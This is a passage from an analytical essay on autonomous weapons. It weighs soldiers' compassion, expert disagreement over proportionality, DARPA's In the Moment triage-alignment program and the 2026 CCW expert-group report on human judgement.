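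Different things seem to have stopped the soldiers in these cases, though people often group them together as examples of compassion. At Anzio it probably was compassion, or at least fellow feeling with a man who liked good weather. The sniper was mostly concerned with his own part in the killing, since he accepted that the bather would die and only refused to be the one who killed him. In Baghdad the reason may have been a sense that one does not shoot unarmed men in the back, whether or not they have surrendered.

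The soldiers held their fire because they recognized that the Afghan girl was a child. Scharre writes that "no one needed to appeal to empathy", and that the idea of shooting her didn't come up. The soldiers had learned long before the mission that decent people don't shoot small children, and this, rather than pity in the moment, ruled the option out before anyone considered it.

SOFREP's *War Stories*, an essay by an Iraq War veteran, describes a similar case in which affection probably also played a part. A six-year-old girl used to visit an American outpost, where soldiers gave her candy and hugs and she gave them flowers. During firefights, she sometimes carried ammunition across the street to the insurgents. The rules of engagement allowed the soldiers to shoot her, but nobody ever did.

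These differences affect what a machine would need to behave as the soldiers did. To spare the Afghan girl, it might need only to recognize a child and have a rule about children. Sparing the German at Anzio would require it to notice that he was enjoying the sun and judge that this outweighed a clear military reason for killing him. The sniper's reluctance saved nobody, so there is little reason to copy it.

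### Compassion as a check on killing

In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch argued that compassion is an important check on the killing of civilians. Soldiers can identify with the people in front of them, which makes them reluctant to do harm even when they have orders or an excuse. Robots would have no such reluctance. The group was particularly worried that dictators, who have always had to fear that their troops would refuse to fire on their own people, would not have to fear this from robots.

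Schmitt and Thurnher correctly reply that emotion also drives people to commit atrocities, but this does not settle which effect is larger. Their reply also only partly answers the point about dictators, because a dictator who orders a massacre needs his soldiers to be obedient, not angry, and a weapon without anger would suit him just as well.

Scharre thinks such moments of mercy are rare and warns against overstating them. He is more concerned about how people who launch autonomous weapons would feel about the deaths that followed. He draws on the Army psychologist Dave Grossman, who argued that most people resist killing but that distance and shared responsibility weaken this resistance. According to the Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, only 15 to 20 percent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy, but nearly all machine-gun crews did. This was perhaps because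 each crew member could tell himself that the others were doing the killing. Historians have since questioned how Marshall arrived at his numbers. After the war the Army began training soldiers on pop-up targets shaped like people, and by Vietnam the share who fired had risen to 90 or 95 percent.

If Grossman is right, a person who launches an autonomous weapon may feel that the weapon is doing the killing. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, called this kind of effect a "moral buffer". It is a particular problem for Schmitt and Thurnher, because their defense of autonomous weapons relies on commanders taking a launch as seriously as they would take the killings.

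Compassion can also influence decisions made far from the battlefield. In 1991, according to Scharre, pictures of American aircraft bombing retreating Iraqi troops led President George H. W. Bush to end the Gulf War early. Autonomous weapons would not have prevented that decision, since pictures of a machine's attacks can also trouble a president. But someone has to see the pictures, and a weapon that operates out of contact with its users may not send any.

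### What American troops reported in 2006

The Army collected some evidence on how its own troops behaved. Between August 28 and October 3, 2006, military medical experts surveyed American troops in Iraq for the fourth report of the Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV). The news report *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007) called it the first survey of ethics among American troops in combat. The survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

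The Sun Journal reported that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines in the 2006 survey said noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and that about a third of troops said they had insulted noncombatants. Scharre, who combines this survey with one from 2007, writes that over a third of junior enlisted soldiers would allow torture to obtain important information about insurgents. Fewer than half would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. About 5 percent said they had hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily, which would be roughly 88 of the 1,767 people surveyed in 2006.

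The acting Army surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. The same was true of soldiers who had seen a lot of combat or had symptoms of a mental health problem. The finding about anger fits Schmitt and Thurnher's argument, but the survey can't show that anger caused the mistreatment. Heavy combat might cause both, and a soldier who has hit a civilian may be angrier afterwards.

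Even if anger was the cause, removing it might not prevent most of the mistreatment. Suppose a quarter of the troops were very angry and 8 percent of them had hit someone, compared with 4 percent of the rest. The overall rate would be 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 percent. If the angry troops had behaved like the others, the rate would have fallen only to 4 percent.

Troops may hide what they have done, even when promised anonymity, so the 5 percent figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Official records would probably be less reliable, given how few troops said they would report a comrade. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that troops with such thoughts "did not act on them", which is hard to reconcile with the troops who said they had. Scharre writes that the military stopped asking about ethical behavior after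 2007, so later surveys could not settle the matter.

The survey is also of limited use for comparing soldiers with autonomous weapons. A robot would not abuse prisoners out of spite, but people fear that autonomous weapons will kill, and how often soldiers hit, kick or insult people is a poor measure of how often they kill unlawfully. The findings also don't show how often soldiers decided not to shoot someone they could lawfully have shot. Armies investigate some wrongful killings but have no reason to record cases like that of the Afghan girl, which is known only because Scharre wrote about it.

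### Heller's idealized soldier

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argued that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and acts on his decisions. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and Heller cites decades of psychological research on how badly people make decisions in such conditions. He expects that weapons will eventually comply with the law of war better than soldiers do.

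Heller thinks compassion is a weak reason to prefer people to machines. The law already forbids intentional attacks on civilians, so compassion adds nothing to their legal protection, and the law does not require soldiers to spare combatants who are still able to fight. Compassion also can't prevent accidents, because a soldier who mistakes a civilian for a fighter doesn't know there is a civilian to spare. Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

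That last argument leaves out the possibility that compassion might prevent some misidentifications. Someone who is reluctant to kill has a reason to look again before firing, and may then see that what looked like a rifle is a rake. Nobody seems to have measured how many such mistakes compassion prevents.

Heller also says that most modern warfare is too remote for compassion to matter, and that a drone operator sees targets as little more than moving smudges. But Scharre writes that drone crews may watch a man for days or weeks through high-definition cameras and then see his relatives collect the body. Reports of post-traumatic stress among the crews suggest that Scharre is closer to the truth about drones, but Heller is surely right about a soldier firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away.

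Heller cites a project that listed 20 conflicts in which people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, to show how often compassion fails. Because soldiers so often carry out unlawful orders, he thinks a weapon programmed not to attack anyone it had identified as a civilian would be an improvement. Several roboticists believe programmers could make this rule impossible for commanders to override. But the governments and armed groups responsible for massacres would choose the software for their own weapons and would have little reason to include the rule, so it would mostly improve the conduct of armies that need it least.

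Finally, Heller denies that sparing enemy soldiers is always good. The German at Anzio might have gone on to murder prisoners or Jews. If many soldiers refused to kill enemies they could lawfully kill, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending itself against aggression. This is the sergeant's objection on a larger scale. It is a good argument against the idea that mercy to combatants is always humane, but not against sparing the Afghan girl. Although she had endangered the team, very few people would say that the soldiers should have killed her to protect the team.

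Heller would instead have people make the judgments earlier. He expects those who program or activate a weapon to decide better than a soldier under fire or an operator watching a screen, because they are away from the noise and fear of battle and have time to deliberate. He adopts Cummings's proposal that people should certify beforehand that a weapon can do its task lawfully, instead of controlling it during the attack. This supports Schmitt and Thurnher's claim that people can make value judgments in advance. But a programmer far from the battle can't see who is on the mountain. Scharre's team made the right decision easily because they could see a little girl, even though they had slept badly, if at all, and had good reason to be afraid.

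### Experience and the value of life

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars of the ethics of war, answered Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They object that machines have no experiences, are not sensitive to vulnerability, and "lack a conception of the value of life" or of the horror of a violent death. They argue that critics can make this objection without believing in an ideal soldier, since even a flawed soldier understands what it means to kill someone. They think those who wrote the law of war assumed that the people applying it would understand this.

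Schwarz and Renic also doubt that programming a weapon is the same as deciding to kill. Heller had compared autonomous weapons with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing exactly who is there. They reply that even those soldiers know what a human target is and can take responsibility for shooting at one.

Schwarz and Renic argue that Heller himself idealizes, because he compares real soldiers with imaginary machines. Some of his evidence for accurate recognition came from companies selling the technology, including a promotional video for a system that detects concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Schwarz and Renic look at how armed forces use targeting software now. They cite a journalist's account of Project Maven, an American system in which operators could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour by repeatedly pressing "Accept". At that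 rate, operators have 45 seconds per target. Like the officers who reportedly rushed through Lavender's names, they understand the value of life but have little time to use that understanding.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller accepted that people should distrust the companies' claims, but said his argument never depended on perfect machines. He would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it complied with the law there at least as well as human soldiers, and the state that wanted to use it would always have to show this. He thought weapons might meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in dense cities it might take decades or never happen.

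He then asked why a machine's lack of a conception of the value of life should lead to more violence. If critics say it would, they are making a prediction that tests could in principle confirm or refute. If it wouldn't, he thinks they are asking civilians to die so that a human can make the decision. He said he would gladly join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if the weapons turned out to be worse than soldiers, and complained that his critics named no evidence that would change their minds.

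This is a fair challenge, and Schwarz and Renic's essay does not fully answer it. The case of the Afghan girl partly does, because knowing what a child's death means changed what the soldiers did. Her case also shows a limit of Heller's test, which measures compliance with the law. If Scharre is right that the law allowed an attack, a weapon that shot her would have complied. A state could run thousands of trials, find fewer violations than among its soldiers, and never learn that its weapon killed children whom the soldiers would have spared.

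Heller could repair the test without giving up his approach. He says his real aim is to minimize civilian casualties and unnecessary suffering among combatants, and he concedes that compliance with the law is only an imperfect means to it. The test could therefore require a state to show that its weapon killed no more children than its soldiers did, whatever the children's legal status. The comparison would still be empirical, but the state would first have to decide which lawful killings to count as failures, and it could not settle that by experiment.

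The burden of proof is also harder to meet than it sounds. Marta Bo, another participant in the exchange, pointed out that without good statistics on soldiers' mistakes, there is nothing clear to compare a weapon with. Heller answered that psychologists have studied soldiers' decision-making well enough to estimate how often soldiers make mistakes. But a state eager to field a weapon would presumably choose the estimate that made its soldiers look worst, so under Heller's proposal someone else would have to judge whether the state had met the burden.

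### Whether emotion marks the moral difference

Some critics make emotion part of the argument about human dignity, which came up with the Korean sentry gun. They say that someone who can't feel the gravity of killing can't kill with respect, so a machine always kills disrespectfully. The philosopher Daniel Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, gives four reasons why the capacity for emotion cannot do this work:

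1. If dignity depends on whether the victim feels humiliated, the killer's emotions are irrelevant. People under a bomber don't care whether it has a pilot.
2. Soldiers often lack the required emotions or have no time for them in battle. If killing without them is wrong, most killing by soldiers is wrong too.
3. Emotions can make soldiers treat people worse. Lim cites the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's suggestion that, in Iraq in 2007, emotion led an American helicopter gunner to mistake a journalist's camera for a gun.
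4. Machines might one day have emotions. Many philosophers think that a mental state such as fear can exist in different physical materials, much as both birds and airplanes can fly.

Lim himself has doubts about the argument from the victim's feelings. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man doesn't know that his whole life is a television program, and Lim thinks the producers humiliate him even though he doesn't feel it. Likewise, a killer's attitude might wrong a victim who never learns of it.

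The argument about what soldiers actually feel is stronger. A rifleman trying to survive an ambush does not think about the value of his enemy's life, and few people think he acts wrongly because of this. A critic can reply that the rifleman had the capacity to feel something, even if he didn't. But it is hard to see how an unused capacity shows respect to the man he shot.

Barrett's account of the gunner resembles what Navy doctors thought had happened aboard the ship that shot down Iran Air 655, where frightened people saw what they expected to see. A machine that could feel fear might also mistake cameras for guns, so engineers would have to find a way to give it pity without panic. Current weapons design is far from producing machines with emotions, since even Arkin's simulated guilt involves no feeling.

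Lim's reasons undermine the claim that killing without emotion is disrespectful whatever its results, but they are weaker against the simpler claim that emotion sometimes saves people whom a machine would kill. To answer the simpler claim, a defender of autonomous weapons has to show either that emotion saves few people compared with the number killed out of anger and panic, as Heller believes, or that a machine could save the same people another way.

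### A rule against firing on children

A programmer who had read Scharre's book could add a rule that the weapon must never fire on a child. If the weapon's sensors recognized the Afghan girl as a child, the rule would have spared her without anyone having to foresee the goats or the radio. It would also have spared the girl who carried ammunition in Iraq. Most people asked in advance whom a weapon should never shoot would probably mention children first, so this case is weaker evidence than it appears that programmers cannot anticipate moral judgment.

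The rule still needs a doubt threshold, because a distant figure might be a child or a small man. The weapon would hold fire when the probability that the figure is a child reaches that threshold. If the threshold were 50 percent, the weapon could fire at ten figures who each had a 40 percent chance of being a child, and on average four of them would be children. If it were 5 percent, the weapon would spare almost every child and many short fighters.

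A rule against shooting children would also need an exception for a child who is about to kill someone. If a boy of 14 were firing a machine gun at Scharre's team, most soldiers would shoot back, however much they hated it. But someone would have to define "about to kill." The Afghan girl's report brought armed men up the mountain soon afterwards, so a loose definition would include her, and the weapon would kill her.

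The soldiers also had choices that the rule doesn't mention. They could watch her, move, or seize and search the next civilian who found them. A weapon that can only fire or hold fire must either shoot her or let her report their position. If it still had a radio link, it could alert an operator, who might send someone to detain her.

An enemy could also exploit a fixed rule. Fighters who learned that a weapon never fires on children would have a reason to send more children with radios and ammunition. They already take advantage of soldiers' reluctance to shoot children, but they can't be certain that a particular soldier will hold fire. A fixed rule would give them that certainty, so it could lead them to put more children near the fighting even though it protects each child from the weapon.

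Her age was also only part of why shooting her would have been wrong. As Scharre says, she did not understand what she was doing and had not chosen it. The same could be true of a man with a severe mental disability whom fighters had given a radio, or of a farmer whose family they were holding hostage. A soldier who knew about either man might well spare him, but the rule about children would not protect him. A broader rule against firing on people who are not responsible for their actions would cover all three. But no sensor can measure responsibility, so the weapon would have to make the kind of judgment that the rule was supposed to replace.

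Walzer's cases are much harder to turn into rules. A rule against shooting men in the bath would be absurdly narrow and would not protect the German enjoying the sun. A rule against shooting any soldier who posed no immediate threat would cover them both, but it would also forbid most attacks on soldiers who were asleep, eating or driving towards the front. No army would accept that, and Walzer says that killing such men breaks no rule of war. People can admire the soldiers at Anzio without wanting to require every soldier to do as they did. Those soldiers chose to make an exception, whereas a preset rule applies whenever its conditions hold. A programmer could have the weapon spare one lawful target in fifty at random, which might even match how often soldiers are merciful, but the weapon would be as likely to spare a soldier who was taking aim as one who was bathing.

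A ban on using autonomous weapons against people, which the ICRC and Article 36 both propose, would have protected the girl and the German without anyone having to foresee either case. It would leave such decisions to people like Scharre's team, and also to people like the troops who told the Army that they had hit or kicked a civilian.

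## Copying expert judgment: officers, lawyers and DARPA's triage program

The soldiers who never thought of shooting the Afghan girl served in the same army as others who admitted hitting civilians, so anyone who wants a machine to imitate human judgment has to choose whose. Experts such as experienced officers or lawyers who specialize in the law of war seem the obvious choice. But a machine can copy experts as a group only if they more or less agree, and there is good evidence that they don't agree on proportionality. A research program at the US Defense Department tries to avoid this problem by copying particular people.

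### Lawyers, commanders and the bombing of Yugoslavia

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks in 1999 and killed about 500 civilians. A committee then advised the prosecutor of the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, on whether to investigate. In its 2000 report, the committee said that proportionality is much easier to state than to apply. An army may not bomb a refugee camp just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and it may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is plowing nearby. Most cases fall between these two, and in those the committee thought it unlikely that "a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander" would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injuries. It expected even commanders to disagree sometimes, because they differ in training, combat experience and national history.

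The committee proposed that the values be those of a "reasonable military commander". A programmer following this standard would copy commanders rather than lawyers, but the committee hardly explained why. Commanders probably understand military advantage better than lawyers do, though it is less obvious that they are better at deciding what a civilian's life is worth.

The committee's members disagreed about one attack. On April 12, 1999, a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge as a passenger train was crossing it, and bombed the bridge again after the first bomb had hit the train. At least ten people died. The members agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate, but they were divided over whether the crew had been reckless in dropping the second bomb. They had months to consider the attack and could study the cockpit video and a technical analysis of it.

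### How far apart the experts were

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment on whether experts can apply the proportionality rule consistently. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 other Americans who roughly resembled the US population.

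Each participant read about two possible attacks in a war, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small air base. The researchers specified that no other attack would achieve the same result with less harm, so that participants would think only about proportionality. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, with almost any number of civilian deaths, or up to a number of deaths they named. They could also decline to answer.

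No experiment can show which number is right, so the researchers looked for three signs of reliable judgment: whether people agreed with one another, whether they allowed more deaths for a more valuable target, and whether they ignored irrelevant details.

The experts understood the rule in principle. Academics and officers usually named a number, whereas the other Americans divided fairly evenly among the three substantive answers. The experts also tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But their numbers were far apart:

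| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Other Americans | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The table covers only people who named a number, including 99 officers for each target. A quarter of these academics would allow no more than 50 deaths in an attack on the headquarters, and another quarter would allow at least 500. Some very large answers raised the academics' average to 2,027, about 16 times their median.

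Neither academic discipline nor combat experience made much difference. This is some evidence against the idea that fighting gives officers a distinctive sense of proportion, although a sample this small could miss a moderate effect.

The American officers' answers varied far more than the Israeli officers' answers. For the headquarters, the middle half of the Americans' answers spanned 950 deaths, compared with 83 for the Israelis. This is partly because the Americans named larger numbers, and people distinguish less finely between large numbers than between small ones. To allow for this, Statman and colleagues divided each group's range by its median and proposed that a result of 1 or less would show reasonable agreement. Every group scored above 1, with academics from outside the United States closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters, and the American officers furthest away, at 5.43 for the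 same target.

The American officers' median for the headquarters must therefore have been about 175 (950 ÷ 5.43), while the median for all the officers was 50. A weapon's limit would be three and a half times as high if its developer copied the American officers rather than the whole group, though both limits would come from experienced officers.

The Israeli officers' restraint is also hard to reconcile with the October 2023 order that reportedly let officers risk up to 20 civilians to kill an ordinary fighter. The two don't strictly conflict, because the survey took place years earlier and asked about more valuable targets. Still, peacetime survey answers may be a poor guide to what the same army does when it thinks the country is in danger.

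The researchers tested for irrelevant influences by changing the order of the two attacks, describing them as past or future, and telling some participants, before asking about a limit, that an attack might kill 30 civilians. Mentioning 30 influenced the academics and the other Americans, and the order of the attacks influenced the academics. The researchers found no such effects among the officers. A machine trained on the academics' answers would therefore learn partly from how the questions were arranged.

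### What the disagreement is about

The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer, in a commentary published with the study, suggested three causes for the spread: the rule is vague, people have conflicting moral intuitions about killing civilians, and they estimate the military advantage differently. The third cause complicates the results, because the scenarios left participants to judge how badly losing the headquarters would hurt the enemy. Two officers who valued civilian lives identically could answer 50 and 500 if only one expected the attack to shorten the war.

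More detailed scenarios might therefore bring the answers closer together. But Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who with his colleagues had hoped experts could supply a number for converting military value into permitted deaths, said in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that nobody can say what that number is, and that military value is itself subjective.

Kremnitzer proposed asking officers how many deaths among their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. Their answers would be a useful check on any data used to train a machine. If an officer would allow 100 deaths in an enemy town but thought 20 excessive in his own, a machine trained only on his first answer would learn his partiality.

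De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Unreliable Protection* that the results cast doubt on how well the rule protects civilians, even when armies try to follow it. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan still want to keep the rule because experts agree about extreme cases. Amichai Cohen thinks people who search for the right number misunderstand the rule. In his view, it protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. If he is right, a machine that copied officers' numbers would copy the least useful part of what they do.

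### DARPA's program for decisions without a right answer

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military, began a program called In the Moment in 2022. Its manager, Matt Turek, explained in the announcement that developers normally test software by comparing its answers with answers that people agree are right (DARPA, 2022). They can't do this for decisions on which experts disagree.

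According to Defence Connect's *DARPA assesses algorithmic decision-making for defence operations*, DARPA took from medical imaging the idea that an algorithm can count as comparable to human experts if its answers fall within the spread of theirs. This is a sensible test for tracing the edge of a tumor, where radiologists' lines lie close together. It would be far too easy to pass for the attack on the headquarters, because limits of 100 deaths and 400 deaths would both fall within the middle half of the academics' answers.

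In the Moment therefore measures how closely software matches an individual's judgment, and whether people would then let it decide for them. Turek (2024) defines trust here as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. The program began with battlefield triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first when there are too many to treat at once.

Doctors disagree about triage too. Of the physicians interviewed in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, some relied on official checklists, some wanted to do the most good overall, and some put the most urgent patients first. Several said part of the decision came from personal experience and could not necessarily be quantified.

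DARPA (2023) assigned different companies to measure people's attributes, build the software and evaluate it. This separation is good practice, although the evaluation team's later presentation also lists researchers from two of the other companies.

### How the software copies a medic

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, list four attributes that the evaluation measured:

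- *Merit focus* is how far someone favors patients who were not to blame for what happened.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone favors patients from his own unit or close to it.
- *Personal safety* is how much priority someone gives to his own safety when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

The researchers first give a medic difficult cases and use his choices to estimate his level of each attribute. These levels form his profile.

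A language model then reads a new case. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains that the model rates how strongly each option reflects each attribute, with the help of a few examples, and writes out its reasoning. A simple calculation, not the model, picks the option whose ratings are closest to the medic's profile.

Suppose a soldier from the medic's unit causes an explosion that injures him and a bystander equally badly. In this illustration, the language model scores treating the soldier first at 0.1 for merit focus and 0.9 for affiliation focus. It scores treating the bystander first at 0.9 for merit focus and 0.1 for affiliation focus.

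One medic has a profile of 0.4 for merit and 0.8 for affiliation. The straight-line distance from his profile is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.32 to the first option and √(0.5² + 0.7²) = 0.86 to the second, so the software treats the soldier. Another medic, with 0.8 for merit and 0.6 for affiliation, is 0.76 from the first option and 0.51 from the second, so the software treats the bystander.

Matching a different medic requires only a different profile, because the model's ratings stay the same. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the paper that presents the method, uses this to test large numbers of profiles. Six attributes with seven levels each give 7⁶ = 117,649 possible profiles.

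Earlier versions steered the language model with written descriptions. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), researchers interviewed triage experts and wrote scenarios whose possible answers showed a high or low level of an attribute such as fairness or risk aversion. *DecisionFlow* (2025) contains descriptions of such attributes for military triage. One description of "low fairness" mentions criteria that "reflect the unique demands" of the setting, a phrase that could apply to almost any military medic. A numerical profile is less vague, and people can inspect it.

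The method still involves value judgments that the medic never makes. Researchers choose which attributes to measure, and they have changed the list more than once. They also choose how much each attribute counts towards the distance. In the example, the software would treat the soldier for the second medic too if affiliation counted more than three times as much as merit. Kitware has since added a step that predicts how relevant each attribute is to the case. This is probably an improvement, since a medic's concern for his own safety shouldn't affect a case with no danger, but it leaves part of the judgment about what matters to the software.

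The language model's ratings are another source of judgment. In a case from *ALIGN* (2025), a medic must decide whether to treat a thief first because the thief's injuries are more serious. A model without a profile treated the thief first. A medic with a strong merit focus might not, depending on how serious the theft was and how much worse the thief's injuries were. If the model rates these facts differently from the medic, his profile will produce choices he wouldn't make.

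### What the trials found

The latest trials took place at two British military sites in October 2025. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the British defense laboratory Dstl, describes the design but gives no results. Researchers measured medics' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The medics reviewed decisions by a supposed lead medic, whose attributes either matched theirs or did not, and said whether they would delegate to him. They learned only afterwards that he was an AI system. DARPA had planned similar concealment from the start. Turek said in I-Connect007's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* that people judging the decisions would not know which came from software.

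The American results are more informative. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military participants, mostly combat medics, and reported results for 64. Each saw decisions from software that matched the participant's own profile, software that clashed with it and software with no profile. Participants chose the matching software over the software with no profile 85 percent of the time when they had to pick one. According to Kitware, the program's goal was to raise this figure from 60 to 85 percent.

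The effect on trust was real but small. The correlation between how closely the software matched a participant and how much he trusted it was about 0.22, so matching accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. This is compatible with the 85 percent figure, because someone can clearly prefer one of two programs without trusting either with his patients. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a journal article from October 2025, reported the same general relationship.

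McVay and colleagues also found that participants' profiles predicted some of their actions in a less restricted virtual reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This is better evidence for the method than the preference scores, because it suggests that the profiles capture something about how people behave as well as how they answer questionnaires.

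None of these results shows that the software made good decisions, and a medic may trust software that shares his faults. The program deliberately avoids the question of whether the decisions are good, since it studies cases with no agreed right answer. As late as September 2025, DARPA (2025) wrote in a notice to companies, "We need to understand what to align to."

### From triage to attacks

DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024) describes the aim of In the Moment as algorithms that people trust to make decisions independently in difficult domains. In the Moment is not a weapons program, and its second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity. But an army could conceivably apply the same method to attacks. The attributes might then be willingness to risk civilians, willingness to risk one's own troops and tolerance of doubt about a target.

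The triage results offer some support for this, since they suggest that professionals differ in measurable ways and that software can reproduce some of those differences. Weighing personal safety, one of the four attributes, also resembles the choice commanders face when they can protect civilians by endangering their own troops.

However, a commander has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which has no counterpart in triage, where a medic compares patients with one another. People disagreed about the headquarters at least partly because they could not agree on what the military advantage was worth. A profile of a commander would need an attribute for how much he values military advantage, and that might change as the war went on.

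The law also limits which preferences a machine may copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which medics treat the wounded. A medic may perhaps favor his own unit when injuries are equally serious, as in the British scenarios, but it would be illegal to use software that gave his preference enough weight to override urgency. A commander's tolerance for civilian deaths might also be so high that a weapon should not copy it. Someone would have to decide which profiles were acceptable, and the experts would disagree about that too.

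In the Moment also asks medics, rather than the people the software may harm, whether they would delegate to it. A similar test for weapons would ask commanders, and if they are like the medics, they would tend to prefer software that reflects their own values. A commander who accepts a lot of civilian harm would then prefer a weapon that allows it, and his trust in that weapon, though real, would not reassure the civilians.

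Finally, patients sorted by a triage program can usually be given some treatment, and people can often correct the program's mistakes. If it sends a medic to the wrong patient first, the medic may still reach the other in time. A weapon's mistaken attack usually can't be reversed, so evidence that would justify trying software in triage would not be enough to justify trying it in a weapon.

### Testing a language model on the same attacks

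An army that used this method for attacks would need to know whether the language model rated them consistently. Researchers could test this with the Statman experiment by giving a model both scenarios hundreds of times and recording the limit on deaths in each answer. They could then check whether the limit was higher for the headquarters than for the air base, and whether it changed when they reversed the order of the scenarios, described the attack as already carried out or mentioned 30 deaths.

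A model that failed these checks would clearly be unsuitable, but if two models passed, the results could not show which to use. Suppose one model always answered 100 for the headquarters and 40 for the air base, however the researchers worded the question. It would be more consistent than the academics and less open to irrelevant influences. Another company's model that always answered 400 and 150 would pass the same checks.

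A model's training data might also include accounts of the experiment. If the model's answers were close to the published medians, researchers could not tell whether it had assessed the attack as an expert would or had reproduced the experts' answers. To find out, they would need new scenarios and officers' answers to them.

This matters even if people still approve every attack. HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, notes that armed forces already use AI to help identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate civilian harm. If an AI system also suggested how many deaths were acceptable, that number could influence the officer's answer, much as the mention of 30 influenced the academics.

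### Matching a judgment and having the authority to make it

Even if an assistant can predict every decision a minister will make, he may not sign orders in her name without her authorization. If he does, it's no defense that she would have signed them. Similarly, if software perfectly matched a general's decisions, its output would be evidence of what the general would decide, but the software would not have the general's authority.

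According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the general supplies that authority when he launches the weapon. This works if he knows the profile and thinks it suits the battle. It is less clear that he has decided anything if the profile belongs to a group of officers he has never met, or if he trusts it only because its choices usually match his.

Expert disagreement weakens the argument, often implied by critics of autonomous weapons, that having a human weigh each attack protects civilians. The protection depends heavily on who decides. If planners expected an attack on the headquarters to kill 100 civilians, an officer whose limit was 30 would refuse and one whose limit was 200 would approve, and both limits were ordinary in the experiment. A weapon with a limit of 50 would never carry out that attack, and people could at least debate the limit before the war.

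The same disagreement is a problem for the defenders. Schmitt and Thurnher say a limit only has to be reasonable, but if numbers from 30 to 200 are all reasonable, that requirement hardly restricts whoever sets the limit. Copying one officer's judgment into every weapon would also spread his mistakes, whereas today an officer who is far too permissive affects only the attacks he approves.

Because experts disagree, it matters more who chose the machine's answer and whether anyone can hold that person to account. If they agreed, the dispute could be mostly about accuracy, and there would be a strong case that a machine that reliably gave their answer was good enough. The disagreement supports the critics' demand for an identifiable human decision, but it doesn't show that someone has to make that decision at the moment of attack. A defense minister who publicly set a limit and defended it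 in parliament might be more accountable than an anonymous officer who approved a single strike.

A more modest use of copied judgment would rely on the experts' agreement about extreme cases. A weapon could hold fire whenever nearly all experts would find the civilian harm excessive, and refer any other attack that might kill civilians to a person. But Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan say that most attacks fall between the extremes, so such a weapon would rarely act on its own near civilians.

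## The 2026 Geneva text on human judgement

Software that matched a general's decisions would still lack his authority. Governments have spent more than a decade discussing what a person must decide before a weapon may attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement. The report requires human judgment, but its wording seems to let people exercise it before launch.

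The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus of 128 countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report at a meeting the following week. He called it a "monumental result", according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

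The report is not a treaty. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last day of the talks that the elements create no new obligations, and that the word "must" in them only restates duties a country already has. Türkiye, like the United States, has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it may consider itself bound by fewer of those duties than the Protocol's members are.

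### Which weapons the text covers

The text characterizes an autonomous weapon by what it can do. The chair explained that the group had rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function. If the Korean sentry gun has an automatic mode, it would therefore seem to count as autonomous even if the army kept that mode switched off. A government could not exempt a weapon by promising that an operator would normally approve each shot.

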